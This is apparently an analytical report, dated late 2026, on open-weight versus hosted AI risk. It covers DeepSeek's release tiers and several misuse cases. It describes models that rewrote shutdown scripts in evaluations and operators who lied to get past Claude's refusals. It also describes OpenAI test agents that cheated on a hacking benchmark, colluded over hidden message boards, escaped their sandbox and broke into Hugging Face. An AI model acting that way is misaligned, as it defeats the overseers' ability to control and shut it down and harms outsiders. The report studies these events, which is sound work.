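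Two government institutes have estimated how far open models are behind closed ones. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber capabilities of the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind those of the best closed models, according to Hedlin. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier on a broad set of benchmarks. The British estimate measures the cyber capabilities of the best open models, while the American one measures the general ability of a single model, so the two figures don't show that the gap narrowed between April and July.

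If the British estimate is right, an attacker whom OpenAI or Anthropic would have banned can download an equally capable model about half a year later. In the meantime, defenders can use the hosted model to find and fix flaws in their own software, if the host gives them access. The delay looks better to someone worried about concentrated control, because everyone else the hosts would turn away also gets a comparable model within months, although the hosts' customers will have a better one by then.

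### What DeepSeek promised

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risk, its term for the large-scale harm that very capable models might cause. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation includes persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model, for example because it copies or improves itself.

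DeepSeek said in the summary that it remains committed to open weights, but it now decides separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval to offer a model on the website or through the API does not authorise releasing it for download. DeepSeek could therefore offer a model to the public for months, or indefinitely, without releasing the weights.

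DeepSeek's conditions for releasing a model's weights depend on how the model compares with its rivals. DeepSeek places the model in one of three tiers in each risk area. This table combines the accounts in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

| Tier | The model's capability in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
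|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse the risk against its red lines, reduce it, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Show a documented safety margin below the red lines and get the committee's approval |

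A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek says a release must not reach. The analysis estimates how much risk would remain after the company's precautions and how far that risk is from the red line.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek must also test every candidate for open release without its service-side safeguards. The rule is sensible, but the test is less demanding than OpenAI's for gpt-oss because it leaves the model's trained refusals in place.

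DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The company can also invite outside experts. According to ChinaTechNews, the staff who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. DeepSeek also has to state in each future model's documentation which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish.

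### One imagined model

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a new model and scored it from 0 to 100 in each risk area, with higher scores for more dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek has not published a scoring scale, and these numbers are invented.

| Risk area | Best open model | Best closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological threats | 55 | 75 | 50 | L1 |
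| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 65 | 66 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 35 | L1 |

The new model's average is about 55, between 51 for the best open model and 70 for the best closed one. A rule based on averages would put it in L2, even though it is the most capable manipulator available. Such uneven models exist. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, an article on the German site it-daily, reported that the August model had mixed results on general benchmarks but was impressive at detecting security flaws.

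DeepSeek might host the new model straight away, with a filter that blocks attempts to write propaganda. Before releasing the weights, it would test the model in all four areas with the filter off. The committee would have to approve the L2 result for cyberattacks, and the L3 result for manipulation would block the release unless the analysis showed a safety margin. If there were none, DeepSeek could postpone the release, use a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a Chinese technology report, lists all three options.

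Suppose DeepSeek postpones the release, and six months later a competitor publishes an open model that scores 72 for cyberattacks and 68 for manipulation. DeepSeek's model is now below the best open model in every area, so it falls into L1 in all of them. DeepSeek can then publish the weights without asking the committee, even though the model is as dangerous as it was when the policy blocked it.

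DeepSeek could defend this on grounds of marginal risk, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But if the competitor tested nothing, its carelessness has lowered the standard DeepSeek must meet. DeepSeek's red lines could serve as a fixed limit, but only L2 and L3 call for an analysis comparing a model with them.

The strictest tier, L3, may also rarely apply. If open models are generally months behind closed ones, most of DeepSeek's models will fall into L1 or L2. On Concordia AI's results, the August model would have been in L1 in every area. L3 could be easier to reach if American companies reserve their strongest models for a few chosen customers. According to ChinaTechNews, the closed models used for comparison are those available through an API, so DeepSeek might then reach L3 while still well behind the companies' strongest models.

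### Tests of shutdown

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess the August model, V4 Pro 0813, for a fee agreed in advance. Concordia AI says it designed and ran the tests itself and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. But Concordia AI also co-wrote the framework from which DeepSeek took some of its red-line categories, so it isn't a complete outsider.

One set of tests examined what the model did when it was about to be shut down. To keep running, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without service-side safeguards and in 12% with them.

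These percentages don't measure how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary work. Concordia AI found that the model often recognised it was being tested, especially in this kind of test, and warned readers to be careful with the results. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the script as a puzzle it is supposed to solve. The difference between 40% and 12% is more informative because both figures come from the same model, and it suggests that service-side safeguards prevent much of this behaviour.

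In October, a second Chinese group, Fangcun AI, tested a later DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017, through the public API. Fangcun received no money or special access from DeepSeek. The Straits Times reported the results in *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

| Test | Condition | Share of cases in which the model interfered with shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI, V4 Pro 0813 | Without service-side safeguards | 40% |
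| Concordia AI, V4 Pro 0813 | With them | 12% |
| Fangcun AI, V4.1 Flash-1017 | Warned that shutdown was imminent | 39% |
| Fangcun AI, V4.1 Flash-1017 | Also told to allow shutdown | 2% |

The similarity between 39% and 40% is probably a coincidence, since the tests and models differed. Fangcun AI's lower figure is more interesting because if one instruction almost eliminates the behaviour, the model was probably trying to finish its task rather than to preserve itself. Fangcun AI's researchers also attributed the behaviour to a drive to finish the job. Anyone who runs the model can add that instruction, but people often forget to tell software things they consider obvious. The model also seemed to know when it was being tested.

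A model's tendency to try to keep running is less dangerous if the model isn't good at avoiding control. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. Its operator could still switch off the machine. The greater worry is what a stronger model with the same tendency might do.

The assessment also found more immediate problems. V4 Pro 0813 could help a user find and exploit software flaws, though it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help troubleshoot laboratory work, a task that retrained gpt-oss had done poorly. When Concordia AI attacked the model with jailbreaks and adapted them in response to its answers, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Service-side safeguards improved its resistance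 by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

These findings expose a gap in the policy. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 刘 (2026) explains that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that is also inclined to, so it plans to test tendencies as well as abilities. But the tiers compare only abilities. V4 Pro 0813 would have been in L1 for loss of control despite rewriting the shutdown script in 40% of cases, so its weights would not have needed the committee's approval. The ordinary assessment might have caught the problem, but it relies on expert judgement, and DeepSeek has not set a numerical limit.

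### How much the policy shows about DeepSeek

DeepSeek used to disclose very little. When it released V3.2 in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety evaluations in the model's documentation and called it extremely irresponsible if the company had skipped them. The omission was weak evidence of carelessness, because DeepSeek may have run evaluations without publishing them. Three months earlier, DIGITIMES had relayed a South China Morning Post report that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. Experts told the outlet that Chinese firms kept such work confidential because the authorities were watchful and bad news could damage market confidence.

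The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a report on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. The companies had published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, about 31. Many of the others may have been small models that posed little danger, but the figure still suggests that DeepSeek is now publishing safety results when most of its domestic competitors had not.

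The Concordia AI assessment is better evidence than the policy that DeepSeek cares about safety. DeepSeek paid for tests it could not control, and they led to a public report that its model tampers with shutdown scripts. A company interested only in its reputation would be unlikely to take that risk. The policy has not yet required DeepSeek to give up a release it wanted. Exame points out that the company has not closed any particular model.

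DeepSeek deserves some credit for writing its rules before it had an L3 model to release, because a company that sets its conditions in advance can't choose them to suit a model it has just finished. But the rules are vague enough to leave it a lot of freedom. DeepSeek says its red lines are based mainly on expert judgement, and it keeps the record of an L3 model's safety margin internal. Outsiders will be able to see whether the company published the weights and what reasons it gave, but not whether the margin was adequate. Most of the people who decide are its own staff, including members of the product team, who presumably want their product released.

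The company may also have published the policy because of outside pressure. In a new AI safety framework published in September 2026, China's cybersecurity standards committee warned that the most powerful models might get around their safeguards and resist shutdown. Some American politicians want to restrict Chinese models. Even a careless company might publish a policy under this pressure. Rules adopted this way can still prevent harm, but they reveal less about the company's priorities.

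刘 doubts whether AI companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Several American developers have already weakened theirs. The first real evidence of whether DeepSeek will keep its promises will come when one of its models reaches L2 or L3 and a competitor is about to release a similar one.

Keeping that promise would have a downside too. If DeepSeek withheld the weights of its best model, the company alone would decide who could use it, and the Chinese government could give the company orders about access. Users abroad could still download its weaker models, and they would no longer have to worry that anyone could run the most dangerous one privately. But they would lose the protection against concentrated control at the frontier, where it matters most. DeepSeek's policy is easier to defend than closing every strong model, because it withholds weights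 only when there is evidence of danger in a particular area.

### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

*И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that Alibaba and Tencent changed the models themselves, releasing advanced models with reduced offensive cyber capabilities before DeepSeek published its policy. This is a stronger sign of care because the skills used to attack software overlap with those used to repair it, so the companies risk making their models less useful in ways customers may notice. How much protection the change gives depends on whether the companies filtered the training data or only trained the models to refuse.

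Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* reports that Tencent also had two outside groups, Fangcun AI and the Israeli-American company Alice, review the risks of its Hy4 model. Z.ai worked with Concordia AI in September. Outside review is therefore becoming more common among Chinese developers, although the developer usually chooses the reviewer and may pay for the work.

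Moonshot deserves neither credit nor blame for Concordia AI's tests of Kimi K3, because a competitor commissioned the report that included them. But if DeepSeek follows its own policy, Moonshot's decisions will affect what DeepSeek releases. Wherever Kimi K3 is the strongest open model, DeepSeek can publish the weights of models below Kimi K3's level without asking its committee.

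## How people misuse hosted and downloaded models

When Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, it gives up the power to watch how people use the model and to ban those who abuse it. How much this reduces safety depends on how well hosts use that power and how much harm people do with models that no host can monitor. The relevant cases are those where someone set out to misuse a model, not those where strangers hijacked an OpenClaw agent, an agent exceeded its instructions, or a laboratory's own agents attacked outsiders.

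### A spying campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, its hosted coding agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsors it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them.

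An operator chose a target, and the group's software gave Claude one job after another. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. The operator read the findings and approved the break-in. Claude then collected passwords, tried them on other machines, and sorted through the data it found. The operator decided what to steal. In Anthropic's example of the first half, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

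Anthropic estimates from the speed, volume and pattern of the group's requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. This figure measures effort, and people still made the important decisions. But an operator who needs only a few minutes per target can attack many targets at once.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators got around the training by lying about who they were and what the work was for. Most of their other tools were free programs that security testers use every day. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

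Claude's refusals did not stop the attack, and Anthropic's systems detected it only after it had gone on for some time. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned the organisations affected and worked with the authorities. It also improved the filters that look for cyberattacks. Anthropic could have done none of this if the group had run a downloaded model. However, a ban only stops the attackers from using Claude, and Anthropic cannot see what they used next.

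### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outside security researchers immediately criticised the report. Their most serious complaint was that it included no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses and file signatures that let defenders look for the same intruder on their own systems. It also didn't name any victims, so outsiders could not confirm how many break-ins succeeded or how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic later corrected its announcement, which had first claimed thousands of requests per second, to say there were thousands in total, often several per second. Some researchers doubted that a model which regularly failed at simpler jobs they gave it could have done so much for the attackers.

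Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused those behind such reports of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic has an interest in the subject because it sells its models for cyber defence and argues for stricter rules. But the misused model was Anthropic's own closed model, so this is a strange case to use against open weights.

The basic claim is credible because Anthropic has the records of what the group asked Claude to do and has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. The 80–90% figure is much less certain and is best treated as the company's own estimate.

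### Stolen keys and other people's accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes indicators of compromise for several of them, so outsiders can check more of its claims than they could with the earlier report. Anthropic found that the method GTG-1002 used had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can now download software that organises such an attack.

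| Operation | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe; over 300,000 identity records taken from a North African government agency |
| GTG-10007 | A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted; data on students and citizens taken |
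| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Data taken from about 200 customers of a single software company, among other thefts |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets, including political parties and media |

These attackers mostly relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and outdated software. AI made the attacks cheaper and let one person do what had required a team.

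Several of them also got around the host's account checks by stealing API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's program to the host. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such requests seem to the host to come from a legitimate customer, and they can be mixed in with the customer's own. A host can still look for suspicious requests, but it can't rely on knowing who its customers are.

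Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against it. This is encouraging but inconclusive, because the models were new and Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos.

Hosts see more of a propaganda campaign before it starts than after. The same report describes nine influence operations, including one in which a French advertising company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles. A social network usually notices a campaign once the posts are circulating, but Anthropic could see it while the operator was still writing them. Most of the content attracted few real readers. The exceptions were mainly operations that distributed their material through state media, such as a Russian one that used a radio station in the Central African Republic.

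A refusal doesn't always stop the user. The operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, but the operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources. OpenAI described a similar case in its February 2026 threat report. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later requests indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

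### Grok and the photographs of real people

Misusing Grok took much less effort. Shortly before Christmas 2025, Elon Musk's social network X added a button for editing any picture on the platform with Grok, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Users could also ask Grok's account on X to remove the clothes from a stranger's photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly.

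Requests multiplied after 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, separately estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual.

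| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, all posted on 1–7 January | A random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | About 3 million |

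The New York Times used one AI model to find images that contained women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. CCDH also used AI to sort its sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports CCDH's count of 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, which CCDH scaled up to the full set of 4.6 million images.

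With a sample this large, chance could shift the total by only about 1%. The definition matters far more, because CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented. Some of the three million images may therefore show people who had asked Grok to edit their own pictures. The newspaper's lower figure is safer to quote for women, and it is still very large. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

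The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which implies about 23,000 in total over eleven days, but sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes these as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That overstates the evidence, because 23,000 is an estimate rather than a minimum and CCDH's definition is not a legal test.

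Both counts also leave out whatever people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

### How xAI and X responded

X, which xAI owned, first restricted the feature on 8 January by limiting image creation through Grok's X account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but it didn't protect people whose photographs subscribers edited. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people who didn't pay could still edit images too.

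The following week X said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then did not fulfil most requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. On 22 January Conger and colleagues reported that users could still create sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, says that xAI also restricted images of real people in the app and on the website after Ofcom contacted the company. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that, despite these measures, Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented.

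X was also slow to remove images that had already been posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open the image.

People needed only a free account and a one-line request to misuse Grok this way, and X gave them an audience. They didn't need the model's weights, so the failure did not depend on openness. But because xAI ran the only copy of the service, it could change Grok's behavior for millions of users at once. It could also change the rules for one country, and later blocked people in Britain from generating pornographic images.

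If X could stop most of these requests within about two weeks, it could presumably have done so before it launched the button. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when tens of millions of people used the product. She also found that X never mentioned Grok in its three annual risk reports to the EU, and that in one of them it classed the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. Releasing the feature without protections might have been a misjudgement, but X's first step after victims complained in public was to put it behind a paywall, which suggests that the company's priorities were wrong.

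### What regulators could do

Governments could act against Grok because they could order the company to make changes and block the service. Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access, according to SpaceDaily's *California begins probe of Musk's Grok over sexualized AI images* (2026). California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Brazil gave the company 30 days to stop the chatbot from spreading fake sexual content. Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) reported that Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X added safeguards, and that the Philippines, which had also suspended Grok, agreed to restore access after xAI promised to remove the image-editing tools.

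European regulators relied on formal investigations, which have taken much longer. Ofcom and the European Commission opened theirs in January. In February the Irish data protection authority began an inquiry that could lead to a fine of up to 4% of X's revenue, and its British counterpart, the ICO, announced investigations of X and xAI (ICO, 2026). By mid-October Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law. It also said that gaps in Britain's Online Safety Act prevented it from investigating images made in the separate Grok app. The Commission's case was still open in December.

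Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned selling or using AI systems that digitally undress people without their consent. The European Commission has also told Google and Apple to check their app stores for such programs. These measures will work best against hosted services and apps, because a person who already has an image model on their own computer doesn't need an app store.

### Downloaded image models

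Before the Grok scandal, downloaded models were the main known source of AI-generated child abuse images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making these images. Their report draws partly on the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it taken down.

In 2023 IWF analysts studied a dark web forum where users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in one month. The analysts judged nearly 3,000 of them to be criminal. The IWF warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and work offline, where no one could detect them. The number of images posted is not comparable with CCDH's similarly sized estimate for Grok, because the IWF looked at one forum and applied criminal law, while CCDH estimated the output of a whole service and used a wider definition.

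Downloaded models also produce sexual images of adults. For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute searched two large download sites and found almost 35,000 models modified to imitate a particular real person. Of these, 96% imitated women, some of whom had only a small following on social media. Users had downloaded the models nearly 15 million times.

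These figures can't be compared with Grok's either, because a download may lead to no images or to thousands, and not all of them will be sexual. But they show that the harm reaches private individuals as well as celebrities, and that download sites have some influence. Civitai, which hosted most of the models, banned those depicting real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies, though people can still use the copies they saved.

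For this kind of abuse, a developer's decision to publish weights has clearly done harm. The image models involved were far less capable than the language models that governments worry about, and misusing them took little skill. A worst-case test like OpenAI's, which covered biology and cybersecurity, would not have revealed this danger.

### Malware and downloaded language models

Evidence that criminals use downloaded language models in cyberattacks is thinner. In August 2025, weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) that ran the smaller gpt-oss model locally to write its attack code. The program turned out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University. It showed that such an attack is feasible, but it had no victims.

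In November 2025, Google reported that hackers working for Russian military intelligence had attacked Ukraine with malware that used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to write commands. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access. Attackers who use an open model through a host give up much of the privacy they would have if they ran it themselves.

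Criminals sometimes falsely claim to run private models. In February 2026, Google reported that Xanthorox, a tool advertised on underground forums as a custom AI running on its seller's own machines, relied on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. The seller's customers evidently wanted a model that no company could monitor, but the seller apparently found hosted models more useful or easier to obtain.

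### Why more reported cases do not mean more danger

Most detailed accounts of AI-assisted hacking involve hosted models. Nobody can count misuse on private machines the way hosts can on their own servers, so these accounts don't show that hosted models are more dangerous than downloaded ones.

We can't tell from public cases alone whether hosted or downloaded models are the greater problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people misuse hosted models 1,000 times in a year and downloaded models 3,000 times. Hosts notice 30% of the misuse on their servers and publish a tenth of those cases, which gives 30 public cases. Investigators trace 0.5% of the other misuse to a downloaded model and publish every case, which gives 15. The public record then contains twice as many cases for hosted models, even though people misused downloaded ones three times as often. With different assumptions,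 hosted models could be the greater problem.

Hosts also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers more cases but is also selective. It examines 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and includes only accounts with enough detail to classify the user's methods. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware, while 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

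The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic cannot fully separate a change in attackers' behaviour from a change in its own monitoring, there is no useful way to compare its figures with guesses about misuse on private machines.

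A host may report little misuse because it isn't looking for it. Outsiders could count Grok's images because Grok posted them publicly. If it had delivered them privately, the public might have had to rely on a safety team of two or three people to disclose the problem.

The use of AI to make sexual images is easier to study than its use in hacking, because offenders share the images and investigators who find them can sometimes identify the tool. Investigators can seldom tell which model helped write a phishing email or malware. This may partly explain why the evidence seems to link downloaded models with sexual abuse and hosted ones with espionage.

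The absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models is mild evidence that the open models available so far have not made catastrophes easy, since people would notice a catastrophe whatever model had contributed to it. We can infer very little from it about smaller crimes, and even less about stronger models. Özcan and colleagues argue that it is no evidence of safety, which is somewhat too strong, but they are right that without better tracking, harm might be the first sign that a model was too dangerous to publish.

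### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An experiment can avoid this problem because the researchers decide who can use AI and observe every participant. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports the most direct test so far of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that could be misused. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models or only ordinary internet resources. Participants then attempted harmless tasks that resembled steps in making a virus.

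AI made no statistically significant difference to the main result. Of the people with AI, 5.2% (four people) completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) of those without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.6 (a large benefit).

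The trial measured what people could do with a model's answers, whereas OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss measured only what the model could answer. A model can beat experts on written questions about laboratory work and still be of little use to a beginner doing that work. High scores on biology benchmarks, including those of DeepSeek's August model, are therefore weaker evidence of danger than they appear.

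But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The participants were beginners, and a trained biologist might make better use of the same advice. The models dated from mid-2025, and later ones may be better at troubleshooting, where beginners tend to get stuck.

The trial has some bearing on both hosted and downloaded models, though it did not compare them. If open models are less than a year behind closed ones, people can now download models about as capable as those the participants used, and the result is mildly reassuring about them. It does not provide that reassurance about the strongest models of late 2026. According to WDBO, Anthropic has added stronger limits on biological research to its latest models. It can tighten those limits again if a later trial finds a clear benefit, but a developer that had already published the weights of an equally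 capable model could not do so for copies people had downloaded.

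## The Hugging Face attack: a safety failure inside a closed laboratory

Companies often switch off a hosted model's filters and monitors for their own tests. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, with its customer filters turned off. Nobody had told the agents running on those models to attack a real company, but they escaped their sealed-off test environment, reached the internet and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, the platform where many developers publish open weights.

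One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other, which carried out most of the attack, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It harmed an outsider while still inside the company, though people debating release usually assume that the danger begins when a model leaves.

### Why the agents attacked

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code. Some of the tasks may have no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack.

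Each agent was meant to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for others. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, later examined the records at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The research model ran roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

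In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had been trying to get the answers to the test. Wijk and his co-investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Many agents had already worked out the hidden codes by cheating, but expected the scoring program to reject codes obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how a code was obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

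More than 90% of the 533 agents that used the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Some agents refused, and others noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on. OpenAI had trained its models to work together on some tasks, and it believes this habit spread to situations where they were supposed to work separately.

The attack ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers but did relatively little damage. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI later added in its technical report that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories.

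### The warnings OpenAI missed

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Security staff trace an alert to ExploitGym and advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken over an internal software service |
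| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents that have broken into its own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role to the public |
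| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and the outside researchers publish theirs |

The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, which could have caught out a careful company too. The decision to let the test continue in June is stronger evidence of carelessness. So is the restart in July, two days after staff found that agents controlled part of the company's systems. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen it in May. In INSAG's account of how safety cultures fail, minor events that nobody studies properly are an early sign of decline.

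OpenAI published a technical report and an accompanying blog post on 26 August, and accepted slightly more blame in the blog post. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in the blog post that they "should have".

OpenAI had a good reason to run the test without its hacking filters, which would have hidden what the models could do. That reason did not apply to monitoring, because a monitor can raise an alarm without changing the result of a test. The company already used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its models, but none was reading the reasoning of these agents. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too favorable, since the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

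OpenAI had kept the research model's weights to itself. It had a written safety framework, an internal group of safety leaders and a board committee that oversaw safety. None of this prevented the attack, so restricted access doesn't prove that a developer's safety practices are sound. A policy on releasing weights wouldn't have helped either, because a company that planned to publish its model would have to run the same kind of test first.

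### What OpenAI could do that a publisher of weights could not

Once OpenAI knew what its agents had done, it could shut the model down. On 20 July it blocked the test from running. By 23 July it had shut down the work using that family of research models and locked away the weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version it had missed. If OpenAI needed more than a week to find every version on its own computers, nobody could do the same for a model that thousands of strangers had downloaded.

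OpenAI also had the agents' messages and written reasoning, which Hugging Face lacked, so investigators can explain what the agents were trying to achieve. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events in the attack, but it couldn't tell which model was responsible, or even whether it was hosted or downloaded. If someone had run similar agents privately on downloaded weights, investigators might have had only Hugging Face's logs.

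But these powers did little for Hugging Face, which had already detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI could have ended the test in June, before the attack, but chose not to. Control over a closed model protects outsiders only if the developer's staff notice the problem and are willing to interrupt their work. The shutdown did prevent this model from attacking anyone else, which mattered a good deal because on 19 July agents were still breaking further into OpenAI's own systems.

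### Why Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2

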